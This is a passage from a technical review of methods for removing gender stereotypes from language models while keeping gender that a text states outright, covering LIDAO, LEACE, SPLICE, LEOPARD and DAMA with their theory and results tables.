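| The speaker was | 0.5 | 0.6 | Neither |
| brilliant | 0.5 | 0.9 | Tone |
| and she | 1.0 | 0.9 | Gender |
| won a prize | 1.0 | 1.0 | Tone |

In a biased model, "brilliant" might lower the first probability to 0.3, because the model predicts that "he" will follow. "Brilliant" would then carry both kinds of information, although it isn't a gendered word. The word "she" would violate the condition if it made a positive ending less likely.

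To prove independence, let G be the current probability that the passage is about a woman and S the current probability that its tone is positive. The average value of G after the next word equals its current value, and the same is true of S. If the next word can change only one of them, the average of G × S also stays the same. When this holds at every step, the average of G × S over all finished passages equals its value before the first word, which is P(woman) × P(positive). In a finished passage, G and S are each 0 or 1, and their product is 1 only if the passage is positive and about a woman. The share of such passages is therefore P(woman) × P(positive). The same argument works for every other combination of gender and tone, so the two are independent.

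The paper proves the theorem differently, and one step in its proof doesn't follow from the assumption cited for it. The theorem is still true if the condition also covers the first word, which the formal statement leaves out.

Any model that satisfies a constant constraint also satisfies the theorem's condition, because no word can be informative about something that never varies. The most fluent model that meets the theorem's condition is therefore at least as fluent as the most fluent one under a constant constraint. Loosening a rule usually increases fluency but reduces fairness. For example, in *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025), requiring two traits in a description, as in "confident and caring", gave a perplexity of about 30. Requiring only one gave about 20, but then none of the descriptions met the stricter rule. Liu and colleagues' theorem shows that some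 loosening doesn't reduce fairness, but not how much fluency would improve or whether a practical algorithm will achieve the improvement.

### How LIDAO picks what to remove

Before generating each word, LIDAO estimates two losses, which measure how informative the next word will be about the property and about gender. LIDAO has two versions.

The min-based version reduces whichever loss is smaller. Where the next word is likely to be "he" or "she", the gender loss should be large and the tone loss small, so LIDAO removes what little tone the pronoun carries and leaves its gender alone. The product-based version reduces the two losses multiplied together. Its gradient is

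ℓ(a)∇ℓ(g) + ℓ(g)∇ℓ(a)

so each loss gets a weight equal to the size of the other. With a gender loss of 0.4 and a tone loss of 0.1, the update puts four times as much weight on reducing the tone loss.

LIDAO updates the model before every word. It limits only which parameters it updates, choosing some of the model's bias terms (constants that its layers add, unrelated to social bias). The algorithm takes one gradient step on these terms, blends the new next-token distribution with the original one, samples a word and restores the parameters.

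The theorem's guarantee applies to exact mutual information. LIDAO can't compute this, because doing so would require knowing how every possible passage ends. Instead, it uses rough substitutes from UDDIA, a method introduced in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) for reducing bias and toxicity together. For gender, the substitute compares a word's vector with the main direction of the vectors for a list of gendered words. This measures how gendered the word itself is, which is not quite the same as how much it changes the chance that the passage goes on to mention a woman.

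For tone, the substitute loss applies a classifier to the model's internal states. Yang and colleagues used this kind of loss to reduce toxicity, and in LIDAO it also seems to push tone in one direction. Average sentiment rose from 0.36 to 0.40 in GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.43 in OPT, so a weak form of the constant constraint may have returned. The two losses also differ in scale, so the min-based version first divides each by a weighted average of its recent values. It therefore picks the loss that is lower relative to its own recent average, which may not be the one closer to zero.

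### Results on tone

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-2 Large, OPT with 7 billion parameters, and Falcon-7B-Instruct. They used 175 pairs of prompts that Yang and colleagues had drawn from a collection meant to provoke toxic text. The prompts in each pair differed only in their gender words. GPT-2 generated ten continuations per prompt and the other two models generated five, each at most 20 tokens long.

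The main comparison is with UDDIA, which Liu and colleagues ran as a constant constraint, reducing both losses at every word. In the table, sentiment bias is the gap in average sentiment between texts that mention women and texts that mention men. Regard bias is the distance between the two groups' regard distributions, and toxicity bias is the gap between their highest toxicity scores. All three are multiplied by 100. Perplexity comes from the sentiment runs.

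| Model | Method | Sentiment bias | Perplexity | Regard bias | Toxicity bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 4.41 | 22.17 | 3.89 | 9.35 |
| GPT-2 | UDDIA | 2.77 | 32.32 | 2.66 | 11.74 |
| GPT-2 | LIDAO | 0.32 | 27.49 | 2.15 | 9.88 |
| OPT | None | 0.98 | 23.62 | 11.58 | 0.78 |
| OPT | UDDIA | 5.40 | 62.78 | 1.81 | 1.69 |
| OPT | LIDAO | 0.03 | 40.16 | 1.09 | 0.00 |
| Falcon | None | 6.39 | 27.40 | 2.83 | 12.64 |
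| Falcon | UDDIA | 4.54 | 29.03 | 2.56 | 14.94 |
| Falcon | LIDAO | 2.96 | 30.87 | 2.59 | 10.16 |

The sentiment result on GPT-2 matches the theory's prediction. LIDAO left less bias than UDDIA and worsened fluency by about 0.3 bits per token, compared with about 0.5 for UDDIA. LIDAO also had lower bias than UDDIA in eight of the nine comparisons.

Other results are less favourable to LIDAO. It raised OPT's perplexity from 23.62 to 40.16, a large loss of fluency, though UDDIA did worse. In the sentiment runs, Falcon's perplexity was slightly higher with LIDAO than with UDDIA. LIDAO also didn't reduce toxicity bias in GPT-2.

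The sentiment gaps are also small relative to the noise. Individual sentiment scores had a standard deviation of about 0.44. If GPT-2's 3,500 continuations were independent and evenly split by gender, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.5 points on the table's scale. It is probably larger, because texts that mention no gender are excluded. The original gap of 4.41 is probably real, but the difference between 2.77 and 0.32 could easily be due to chance. OPT's original gap of 0.98 is indistinguishable from zero, so LIDAO had little to fix.

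The choice of version also affects the results. The table shows the min-based version for GPT-2 and OPT and the product-based version for Falcon, because those performed better. With the product-based version, GPT-2 had a sentiment bias of 2.96 and a perplexity of 31.88, almost the same as with UDDIA.

The comparison may also understate what UDDIA can do. Liu and colleagues left out its "redo" step, which regenerates a text with a gentler intervention if its perplexity is too high, because they found it added time for little benefit. Yang and colleagues, using redo with GPT-2 Large on the same prompt pairs, reported a perplexity of 22.72, against 24.57 for the unmodified model. Their debiasing-only version intervenes on a word only when the predicted distribution is closer to one gender's typical vocabulary than to the other's by more than a set threshold. Their tests on gender had already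 provided some evidence that selective intervention preserves fluency. Human raters scored the fluency of the debiasing-only version's text at 3.82 out of 5, close to GPT-2's 4.03, while A-INLP got 2.03.

Perplexity is an unreliable measure here. It measures how well a second model, GPT-2 XL, predicts the generated text, whereas the earlier figures measured how well a model predicted human text. Liu and colleagues also discarded texts with a perplexity above 200, which hides the worst failures. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) points out that even repetitive text can have a low perplexity.

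A formula in *AMBEDKAR* (2025), a paper on fair decoding, helps explain why debiasing can lower perplexity. When the original model scores the text, the extra log loss from debiasing equals the KL divergence of the debiased distribution from the original plus the change in entropy, or variety. If the debiased text is much less varied, the drop in entropy can outweigh the KL divergence, and perplexity falls. DExperts, another method in the LIDAO comparison, lowered GPT-2's perplexity from 22.17 to 16.00, but this drop alone doesn't show that it made the model write better.

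Human judges saw little difference between texts by LIDAO and UDDIA. For each model, two annotators compared 70 pairs of texts for fluency and friendliness. On GPT-2, they preferred LIDAO in 22.9% of pairs and UDDIA in 20.0%, and called the other 57.1% a tie. On OPT and Falcon, ties made up 31.4% and 42.9% of pairs. They preferred LIDAO more often on all three models, but each time by only about two pairs.

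### When only the prompt mentions gender

The theorem covers the gender mentioned in the generated text. But if a prompt is about a woman and the continuation is an insult that never mentions her gender, the continuation alone looks unbiased. Liu and colleagues therefore also measured bias using the gender in the prompt and continuation together. By this measure, LIDAO raised GPT-2's sentiment bias slightly, from 1.90 to 2.11, and increased bias in six of the nine combinations of model and property.

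They prove that this combined bias is at most the sum of the bias LIDAO targets and the uncertainty about the combined gender that remains after reading only the continuation. eLIDAO, an extended version, tries to reduce that uncertainty by making the continuation mention the gender. It runs the same model a second time with an instruction to focus on the man or woman in the prompt, and takes the probabilities of gendered words from that run. GPT-2's sentiment bias fell to 0.46. eLIDAO did better than LIDAO in all nine combinations, but in three the bias was still higher than in the original model.

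This remedy is unusual because it reduces bias by making gender more explicit. It is consistent with the theorem, which does not rule out gendered words in themselves.

### From tone to occupations

None of these experiments measured whether a model still predicts "doctor" after "surgery", or "she" after "waitress". But the theorem holds for any two features of a passage, so g can be the occupation the passage mentions. "Surgery" can then make "doctor" more likely, as long as it doesn't change the probability that the passage is about a woman, and "woman" can establish the gender, as long as it doesn't change the probability of any occupation. A later "she" is also allowed, because it adds no information about either. This is very close to what is required for the surgery sentence, because it breaks the link between "man" and "doctor" but keeps the factual gender and the association between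 "surgery" and "doctor".

The condition is stricter than necessary. It rules out "waitress" because the word reveals both an occupation and a gender, but a model that wrote "waiter" and "waitress" equally often could still keep gender and occupation independent overall. The condition also doesn't require correct predictions, so a model that ignored "surgery" altogether would satisfy it.

The practical difficulty is probably greater, because LIDAO needs to reduce one kind of information without disturbing the other, and An and colleagues found that gender and occupation overlap inside models. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) gives an idea of the possible damage, although it switched off selected internal features, which is a different kind of intervention from LIDAO's. For associations between race and names, this reduced bias by 34.2% and raised perplexity by only 3.4%. For gender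 and professions, it reduced bias by just 6.1% and raised perplexity by 70.5%.

### Choosing words or choosing inputs

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) gives another reason to intervene sparingly: the effects of repeatedly shifting a model's internal states can build up over many tokens and make the text repetitive and less fluent. Two other methods from 2026 choose where to intervene, although neither is based on LIDAO's theorem.

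Raheem (2026) observes in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* that most words in a text carry no stereotype. Before accepting a word, the model checks whether it could reinforce one, and only a "yes" triggers a revision. The share of words flagged depends heavily on the model. GPT-4o-mini flagged 13%, while the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 flagged 95.5%.

One of the ten test prompts describes nurses looking to a new lead surgeon. GPT-4o-mini originally continued with "him", and most of the debiased versions used "her". The judge, also GPT-4o-mini, raised the fairness score from 0.30 to 1.00, so the scoring rewards reversing the stereotype as much as removing it. Switching to "her" is not necessarily an improvement by LIDAO's definition, because "surgeon" would still determine the gender if it always led to "her".

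Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Acmite*, select whole inputs. They trained a small add-on to make a model's answers depend less on stereotypes, and switched it on only for inputs that resembled a stored list of stereotypes. On Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, they compared this with leaving it on all the time:

| Test | Original model | Always on | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
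| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 61.26 | 57.51 | 61.60 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.89 | 77.71 | 81.20 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.15 | 69.21 | 76.93 |

Selection recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, mainly because the add-on was off for about 99% of the inputs in the first two tests and 91% in the third. With selection, the StereoSet stereotype score fell from 67.45 to 64.39, and the LM score fell by less than half a point. Selection is an easy way to protect tasks unrelated to gender, but it can't separate the two associations in "The woman performing surgery on a patient is a doctor, and she", because the add-on is either on or off for the whole input.

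## Erasing stereotypes while keeping stated gender

A projection acts on directions in a model's internal vectors, so it might be able to treat "nurse" differently from "waitress", unlike an add-on that is on or off for a whole input. If the stereotype attached to "nurse" and the gender stated by "waitress" lie in somewhat different directions, deleting only the stereotype direction would stop the model from guessing a person's gender but still let it use the gender given in the text.

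INLP makes no such distinction, and other methods have the same problem. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) reports that concept-removal methods tend to delete some desirable features along with the unwanted ones. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduced SPLICE, a projection that deletes one kind of information and explicitly protects another. Holstege and colleagues renamed it SPLINCE for the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

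### What linear erasure requires

Linear erasure means changing a collection of vectors so that no linear classifier can predict an attribute from them better than a constant guess. INLP works towards this by training one classifier after another. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method of the same name (least-squares concept erasure), shows that this training is unnecessary. It proves that linear erasure holds exactly when every component of the vectors has zero covariance with the attribute, meaning that the two have no linear relationship. For an attribute with two classes, such as men and women, this means that both classes have the same average vector.

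The proof uses the convexity of the usual loss functions, which implies that a linear classifier's average loss on the texts about men is at least as large as its loss on their average vector, and likewise for women. If the two average vectors are equal, the classifier therefore cannot do better than one that gives the same answer for everybody. When the averages differ, a classifier can improve on that constant answer by giving a small weight to the direction in which they differ.

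Let x be a vector (with the overall average subtracted), z the attribute and P the matrix that edits x. The covariance after the edit is P Cov(x, z), so P has to send the vector Cov(x, z) to zero. With two genders, that vector is parallel to the line between the two class averages, so P needs to send only that one direction to zero. LEACE therefore deletes one dimension, far fewer than INLP did in GPT-2.

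Many matrices have this kernel, and they differ in where they send vectors outside it. The vectors that a matrix can produce form its range, and a projection leaves any vector in its range unchanged. Casting a shadow on the ground is a projection whose kernel is the direction of the sunlight and whose range is the ground. The projection is orthogonal when the sun is directly overhead and oblique when the sun is lower in the sky.

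An older method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), uses an orthogonal projection. LEACE instead looks for the smallest average change to the vectors:

minimize E‖Px − x‖² subject to Cov(Px, z) = 0

Here E is the average over the data and ‖·‖ is length. The solution is generally an oblique projection. An orthogonal projection sends each point to the nearest point in its range, but the constraint fixes only the kernel, so an oblique projection can use a range that lies closer to the data. LEACE rescales the data to have equal variance in all directions, projects the rescaled data orthogonally and undoes the rescaling. The same solution is optimal for a broad class of distance measures.

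It helps to write the projection out for a single deleted direction a = Cov(x, z). Every projection with that kernel has the form

Px = x − (v·x)a, with v·a = 1

so each method subtracts some multiple of a from each vector, and v determines how much. SAL sets the amount by the vector's position along a itself. LEACE sets it by the best linear estimate of z from the whole vector, which can discount components that merely accompany gender.

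### Protecting a chosen label

Neither method takes any account of what the vectors are for. SPLICE adds a task label y, such as a person's profession, and requires its covariance with the vectors to stay the same:

minimize E‖Px − x‖² subject to Cov(Px, z) = 0 and Cov(Px, y) = Cov(x, y)

The new condition requires P to leave the vector Cov(x, y) unchanged, so this vector must lie in the range of P. For a single deleted direction, the condition becomes v·Cov(x, y) = 0, so the amount that SPLICE subtracts has zero covariance with the label. If the label marks texts about surgery, for example, SPLICE subtracts the same amount, on average, from those texts as from others.

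SPLICE preserves both the size and the direction of this covariance. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) notes that preserving only the size would generally be a weaker condition. Direction matters because an output layer with fixed weights reads information along particular directions, so it could lose a signal that moved to a different one.

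To protect the label, SPLICE has to change the vectors at least as much as LEACE does. The closer Cov(x, y) is to parallel with Cov(x, z), the larger the change. If the two are exactly parallel, the problem has no solution, because P would have to both delete and preserve the same direction. Someone also has to choose which labels to protect, since the guarantee covers only the labels in the constraint. This is straightforward for a profession classifier but harder for a language model, which predicts tens of thousands of different tokens.

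### When the choice of projection matters

SPLICE's extra condition may have no effect on predictions. Holstege and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that if a developer applies a projection and then retrains the final linear layer without regularisation (a penalty that keeps the weights small), all projections with the same kernel give the same predictions. SAL, LEACE and SPLICE share a kernel, so their predictions are the same in this case.

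To see why, let A and B be two projections with the same kernel. B removes x − Bx from the vector x. This removed part lies in B's kernel, because applying B to it gives Bx − Bx = 0. It therefore also lies in A's kernel, so A(x − Bx) = 0, which means that

Ax = A(Bx)

Ax and Bx are therefore linear functions of each other. If a final layer with weights w makes some prediction from Ax, a layer with weights Aᵀw makes the same prediction from Bx. The two retrained layers can represent the same set of predictors, so they reach the same optimum.

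The argument fails if the final layer can't adapt freely. With regularisation, one projection may need larger weights than another to give the same prediction, and the penalty then favours different solutions. A fixed layer can't adapt at all, and language models usually have a fixed output layer because the point of editing their vectors is to avoid retraining. That layer still applies weights that suit the original vectors, so the range of the projection affects every prediction.

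### Equal averages and unequal pairs

Linear erasure makes averages over a data set equal, but this doesn't guarantee that the local bias in a counterfactual pair disappears.

The earlier surgery example, in which seven in eight texts about men but only one in eight about women mention surgery, shows how much local bias can remain. Here z is gender and y is whether the text mentions surgery. The table gives the probability of "doctor" for a man and a woman who are both performing surgery. The last column gives how much higher "doctor" scores than "nurse" on average across all the surgery texts. All three methods subtract the average from the vectors first and add it back afterwards, so the result for an orthogonal deletion differs from the earlier one.

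| | Man | Woman | Average advantage of "doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.92 | 0.82 | 2.38 |
| SAL | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| LEACE | 0.78 | 0.94 | 1.44 |
| SPLICE | 0.86 | 0.998 | 2.38 |

After SPLICE, mentioning surgery still raises the score of "doctor" by as much on average as it did before, as intended, while SAL and LEACE lose much of this effect. With all three methods, the model now favours the woman by 10 to 16 percentage points, whereas it originally favoured the man by 11.

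This is because all three equalise the average scores of texts about men and texts about women. The texts about men mention surgery far more often, which raises their average, so a projection has to give a man performing surgery a lower score than a woman doing the same. *LEACE* proves that zero covariance is equivalent to every linear classifier satisfying statistical parity, a fairness standard that compares whole groups regardless of what their members are doing.

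The correlation in this example is deliberately extreme. Without it, all three methods would delete the pure gender axis and treat both people equally. The training texts therefore need to vary in gender while their other content stays about the same, as with INLP. Even then, the result is exact only if swapping gendered words shifts the vectors in the same direction in every context.

### Pronouns after professions

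Holstege and colleagues tested SPLICE on the distinction between stereotypical and factual gender, using professions that Bolukbasi and colleagues annotated in 2016. Each word has a factual and a stereotype score, which *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (2024) describes as running from −1 for female to 1 for male. "Waitress" should have a factual score near −1, while "nurse" should have one near zero and a clearly negative stereotype score.

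The researchers put the professions into prompts such as "The plumber wanted that ..." and compared the model's probabilities for "he" and "she" as the next word. They then fitted a regression across the professions:

log(p(he) / p(she)) = β₀ + βₛ × stereotype score + β_f × factual score

The exponential of a coefficient is an odds factor. If the stereotype factor is 3, raising a word's stereotype score by one triples the odds of "he" against "she", as long as the factual score stays the same. An ideal intervention would bring the stereotype factor to 1, which means no effect, and leave the factual factor unchanged. The regression is useful because it estimates the two effects separately.

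In this test, the attribute to erase is the stereotype score and the label to protect is the factual score. The results are:

| Model | Odds factor | Original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Factual | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both projections removed most of Llama 2 7B's dependence on stereotypes. If the model chose only between "he" and "she" and had no general preference for either, then for a word with a stereotype score of 1 and a factual score of 0, the original model would choose "he" 78% of the time. This would fall to 46% after LEACE and 44% after SPLICE. Both projections slightly overshoot, so a male stereotype now makes "he" a little less likely.

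The effects on factual gender are less consistent. Under the same assumption, Llama 2 7B would originally choose the wrong pronoun 6.0% of the time for a word that fully specifies a man. LEACE raises this to 7.6%, and SPLICE lowers it to 4.0%. In Llama 3 8B, the error rises from 5.0% to 11.5% with LEACE and to 6.9% with SPLICE. On the regression's logarithmic scale, LEACE keeps 69% of that model's factual effect and SPLICE keeps 88%.

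SPLICE was therefore better than LEACE at keeping factual gender in both models, but it didn't preserve it exactly in either. In Llama 2 7B it made the model rely on factual gender more than before. This is less strange than it looks, because SPLICE preserves a covariance and the table shows regression coefficients. If L is the log-odds of "he" against "she", the regression implies that

Cov(L, factual) = β_f Var(factual) + βₛ Cov(stereotype, factual)

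SPLICE is designed to keep the left side fixed. Suppose the two scores are positively correlated, so words with a male meaning also tend to have somewhat male stereotype scores. Before erasure, both terms on the right are positive, so stereotypes contribute part of the covariance that SPLICE preserves. Erasure removes that contribution, so β_f has to grow to make up for it.

A positive correlation would also explain why the stereotype factor is below 1. Erasure requires L to have zero covariance with the stereotype score. Factual gender still affects L, so if words with male meanings have higher stereotype scores, βₛ must be negative to bring the covariance to zero. The ratio of βₛ to β_f should then depend on the professions and not on the method. In Llama 2 7B, the ratio is −0.065 for LEACE and −0.074 for SPLICE, close enough to make this explanation plausible.

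But it doesn't explain the loss in Llama 3 8B. If the covariance with the factual score had stayed the same, the factual coefficient should have risen there too. The projection may preserve the covariance only approximately on prompts it wasn't fitted on. Another possible cause is that Llama models normalise the length of each vector before the output layer, a nonlinear step that the theory doesn't cover.

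The increase in Llama 2 7B is probably harmless for words such as "waitress", because it makes the correct pronoun more likely, but it could do more harm for words that only weakly specify a gender. The test is also narrow, because it compares two pronouns directly after a short prompt in which only the profession can state a gender. A harder case is "The woman performing surgery on a patient is a doctor, and she", where the model has to keep the gender stated by "woman" after a profession with a male stereotype.

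### Biographies and WinoBias

Holstege and colleagues also tested whether SPLICE protects information about professions, which is closer to the link between "surgery" and "doctor". They used Bias in Bios, the online biographies on which Ravfogel and colleagues had tested INLP. Each biography is labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 occupations. The task was to recognise professors after erasing gender, and the researchers repeated it with increasingly strong correlations between gender and being a professor.

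This is a hard case for LEACE and SAL because the gender direction then tilts towards the profession. When the parameter that controls the correlation was 0.9, LEACE scored 0.07 and SAL 0.001 on the paper's measure of how much covariance with the profession survives. SPLICE preserves this covariance by design and outperformed the other methods on the task.

The covariance figures are striking but don't measure lost accuracy directly. Theorem 2 implies that a freely retrained classifier would predict professions equally well after any of the three projections, so LEACE and SAL can't have destroyed information that SPLICE kept. They left that information in a form that is harder for a classifier with a fixed or regularised final layer to use. This is still a problem for a language model, because its output layer stays fixed.

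WinoBias tests whether a model links a pronoun to the right occupation. It complements the pronoun test because the rest of the sentence determines the right answer. SPLICE gave the best results on two of the three language models, but with so few models, this is weak evidence that it would usually be the better choice.

The approach was less successful inside the models. It had failures in the middle layers, and performance on WinoBias fell as the researchers applied the projections to more layers. This may be because SPLICE controls linear relations between the vectors and the label, which is appropriate just before the linear output layer, but a middle layer passes its vectors to many later layers that combine them nonlinearly. Those layers may depend on patterns that a covariance doesn't capture, so preserving the covariance with a label doesn't guarantee that the model can still use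 the label.

Errors can also build up when several layers are edited, because a projection in one layer changes the input to all later layers. A second projection computed on the original model then no longer fits the vectors it receives. *LEACE* avoids this with concept scrubbing, which goes through the network in order and fits each layer's projection after applying the earlier ones. The erasure condition then holds at every layer, but the layers still receive vectors unlike those they were trained on.

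### What linear erasure leaves behind

Two groups with equal averages can still differ greatly. Suppose that on some axis half of the men's vectors lie at 1 and half at −1, while all the women's vectors lie at 0. Both averages are 0, so linear erasure removes nothing, but a classifier that uses the distance from 0 can tell the groups apart perfectly, and a model's later layers could do the same.

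In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) measured how much gender information survives in this form. They trained small neural networks to predict a person's gender from BERT's vectors for the biographies in Bias in Bios. The networks were right 99.4% of the time with the original vectors and 98.6% of the time after LEACE. Accuracy at predicting occupation fell only from 80.0% to 79.8%, largely because LEACE removed so little information.

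Their own method, LEOPARD, matches the whole distributions of men's and women's vectors instead of only the averages. It measures the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar vectors are within each group with how similar they are across the two groups. With their similarity measure, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. LEOPARD adjusts an orthogonal projection to minimize the discrepancy, and the user decides how many of the 768 dimensions to keep.

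The method works best after LEACE, because matching distributions approximately may still leave a difference in the averages. The table shows the results of this combination, with accuracies in per cent:

| Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (original) | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| 767 (LEACE only) | 98.6 | 79.8 |
| 600 | 86.3 | 76.7 |
| 350 | 67.4 | 72.7 |
| 250 | 59.7 | 70.1 |
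| 150 | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| 50 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Guessing | 53.5 | 33.5 |

Going from 768 dimensions to 250 removes most of the gender information, with a fairly small loss of 10 percentage points in occupation accuracy. Going from 250 to 50 lowers gender accuracy by less than 6 further points and occupation accuracy by another 16.

Partial erasure also made the occupation classifier fairer. With 250 dimensions, the typical gap between how often it correctly identified men's and women's occupations fell from 0.156 to 0.106. The correlation between this gap and the share of women in an occupation fell from 0.84 to 0.13. The remaining gap was still sizeable, but it followed the stereotype much less closely.

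Some loss of context is unavoidable with data like these. In the surgery example, knowing that a text mentions surgery is enough to guess the person's gender correctly seven times in eight. A vector that reveals surgery therefore also reveals gender, so a method that makes the vectors fully independent of gender has to hide the surgery too. Linear erasure can leave some of this information in place because it equalises only the averages. Stronger erasure does not allow this, and it has to delete more context when gender and context are more closely linked in the data.

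Results on a second data set in the LEOPARD paper fit this account. The data set consists of tweets labelled for sentiment and for whether the writer used African-American or standard American English, with sentiment balanced across the two dialects. Two neural methods, FaRM and KRaM, reduced dialect accuracy from 88.0% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%. In the biographies, where gender and occupation are correlated, the same methods left gender accuracy at 56% to 59% and cut occupation accuracy to between 51% and 56%. The two sets of results aren't fully comparable, because the tweet vectors came from a model already trained to recognise sentiment.

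But LEOPARD lost more on the tweets, ending with 57.2% for dialect and 70.2% for sentiment at its strongest setting. Saillenfest and Lemberger say this is because LEOPARD is restricted to projections. If the model stores an attribute nonlinearly, a projection may have to delete many directions to remove it, including some that also carry other information.

Later work has tried to preserve more useful information with more flexible erasure methods. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) measures how useful vectors remain as more of a concept is erased. It finds a better trade-off with vectors from more capable models, which separate different kinds of information more cleanly. The problem may therefore be less severe in these models than the overlap in small, older models such as BERT and GPT-2 suggests.

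*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses a vector into a code and then reconstructs the vector from it. The code must be statistically independent of a sensitive attribute such as gender, and the reconstruction must be as accurate as possible. The paper reports better trade-offs than earlier methods across several data sets and language models. Making the code independent of gender would still remove the stated gender of "waitress" along with the stereotype of "nurse", unless the training labels separate the two, as the scores in the profession data do.

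## Editing model weights for pronouns and translation

Before SPLICE, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022), in *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, tried to delete stereotypes while protecting stated gender in BERT and ELECTRA, small models that fill in a hidden word anywhere in a sentence instead of continuing a text. With Tomáš Musil, they later moved from editing a model's vectors as it runs to editing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A weight edit is permanent and adds no computation when the model runs.

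### Two signals in one sentence

The 2022 study used sentences with gaps for a noun and a pronoun, such as "The ... examined the farmer for injuries because ... was caring". A noun such as "nurse" should not make "she" more likely, but if "she" is already in the sentence, it should help the model choose between nouns such as "actor" and "actress".

Limisiewicz and Mareček measured how strongly a noun affects the pronoun by taking the logarithm of p(he)/p(she) with the noun visible and subtracting the same quantity with the noun hidden. A result of zero means the noun makes no difference. For "nurse", the average over three models was −1.84. With natural logarithms, revealing the word typically divided the odds of "he" by about six.

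They then trained a probe, a simple tool that reads information from a model's vectors. It rotates the vectors into a new coordinate system and learns two weights for each coordinate, one for the noun's stereotype and one for the pronoun's factual gender. Most of the weights shrank to nearly zero, leaving information about stereotypes in 18 to 80 coordinates, depending on the model. One filter blanks all of these coordinates. A protective version keeps a coordinate if its weight for factual gender is larger than its weight for stereotypes.

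The clearest test of the two filters used 8,908 paragraphs in which the model had to fill in a hidden pronoun, usually for a person whose name revealed their gender. The table gives ELECTRA's accuracy in per cent after filtering its top layer. The last column comes from a separate set of ordinary sentences.

| | Pronouns for men | Pronouns for women | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.0 | 62.4 | 49.9 |
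| Stereotype filter | 73.1 | 28.0 | 42.9 |
| Protective filter | 75.7 | 64.2 | 43.4 |

The filters' scores differ by half a point on ordinary words and by 36 points on pronouns for women. Without protection, the model mostly defaulted to masculine pronouns.

Protection worked less well in other models. BERT base lost 7 points of pronoun accuracy with the protective filter, compared with 10 without it. BERT large kept all of its pronoun accuracy when the protective filter was applied to its top four layers, but words with a factual gender, such as "queen", affected its choice of pronoun only about half as much as before.

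### DAMA and the feed-forward layers

In *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (2024), Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil turned to LLaMA, a family of models that generate text. Each layer of such a model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word's vector separately. The researchers used causal tracing to find out which parts carry gender:

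1. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The lifeguard laughed because" and stored its internal vectors.
2. They ran it again with random noise added to "lifeguard", which hid the profession.
3. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the original output of one feed-forward layer at one position, and recorded p(he) − p(she).

For each layer and position, they then fitted a regression across professions:

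p(he) − p(she) = aₛ × stereotype score + a_f × factual score + b

This resembles the regression in the SPLICE experiment, but uses the difference between probabilities instead of the logarithm of their ratio. In the 7-billion-parameter model, gender had a strong effect at the profession in the lowest layers, and at the last word of the prompt in layers 18 to 25 of 32. The researchers chose to edit these mid-upper layers, partly because less factual gender seemed to pass through them. But the two kinds of gender were far from cleanly separated, and the poster for *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* lists as a finding that the same layers store both.

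The editing method, DAMA, treats a feed-forward layer as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the vector that a prompt produces inside the layer, and the value is the output that would make the model predict "he", "she" or "they" next. DAMA finds the values by gradient descent. It then uses a statistical method called partial least squares to pick the directions in the layer's output most closely related to the gendered values. If F is the layer's output matrix and P is the projection that deletes those directions, DAMA replaces F with PF. In LLaMA 7B, it deleted 256 of 4,096 directions in each of nine layers.

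To protect factual gender, the researchers computed the edit only from professions whose names do not state a gender, but the edit still weakened it. The stereotype coefficient fell from 0.235 to −0.005, and the factual coefficient fell from 0.320 to 0.038. After "The boy stayed up because", the probability of "he" dropped from 54% to 9%, and "of" became the most likely next word.

Scores on standard tests hardly changed. The LM score on StereoSet stayed at 95.5, accuracy on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) went from 30.3% to 30.8%, and perplexity rose from 26.1 to 28.9, or about 0.15 bits per token. A fine-tuned version of the same model kept a factual coefficient of 0.261, but its perplexity nearly doubled to 51.1. Choosing between the two by perplexity would therefore favor the edited model, even though it had lost most of its factual gender.

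Both coefficients fell partly because the two pronouns became less likely overall, not only because they became more balanced. After "The nurse laughed because", the probability of "she" fell from 39% to 5% while that of "he" rose from 4% to 5%, so their combined probability fell from 43% to 10%. Qin and colleagues suspected that their own score, also a difference between probabilities, had the same weakness.

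On WinoBias, DAMA narrowed LLaMA 30B's accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 36.0 to 26.7 points, but overall accuracy fell from 71.0% to 63.7%. If the two halves of the test are equal in size, accuracy fell from 89% to 77% on the stereotypical sentences and from 53% to 50% on the anti-stereotypical ones. The gap narrowed only because the model got much worse at the stereotypical sentences. The 13B model shows the same pattern, while the 7B and 65B models improved by 2 to 3 points on the anti-stereotypical sentences.

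### How 2DAMA decides what to spare

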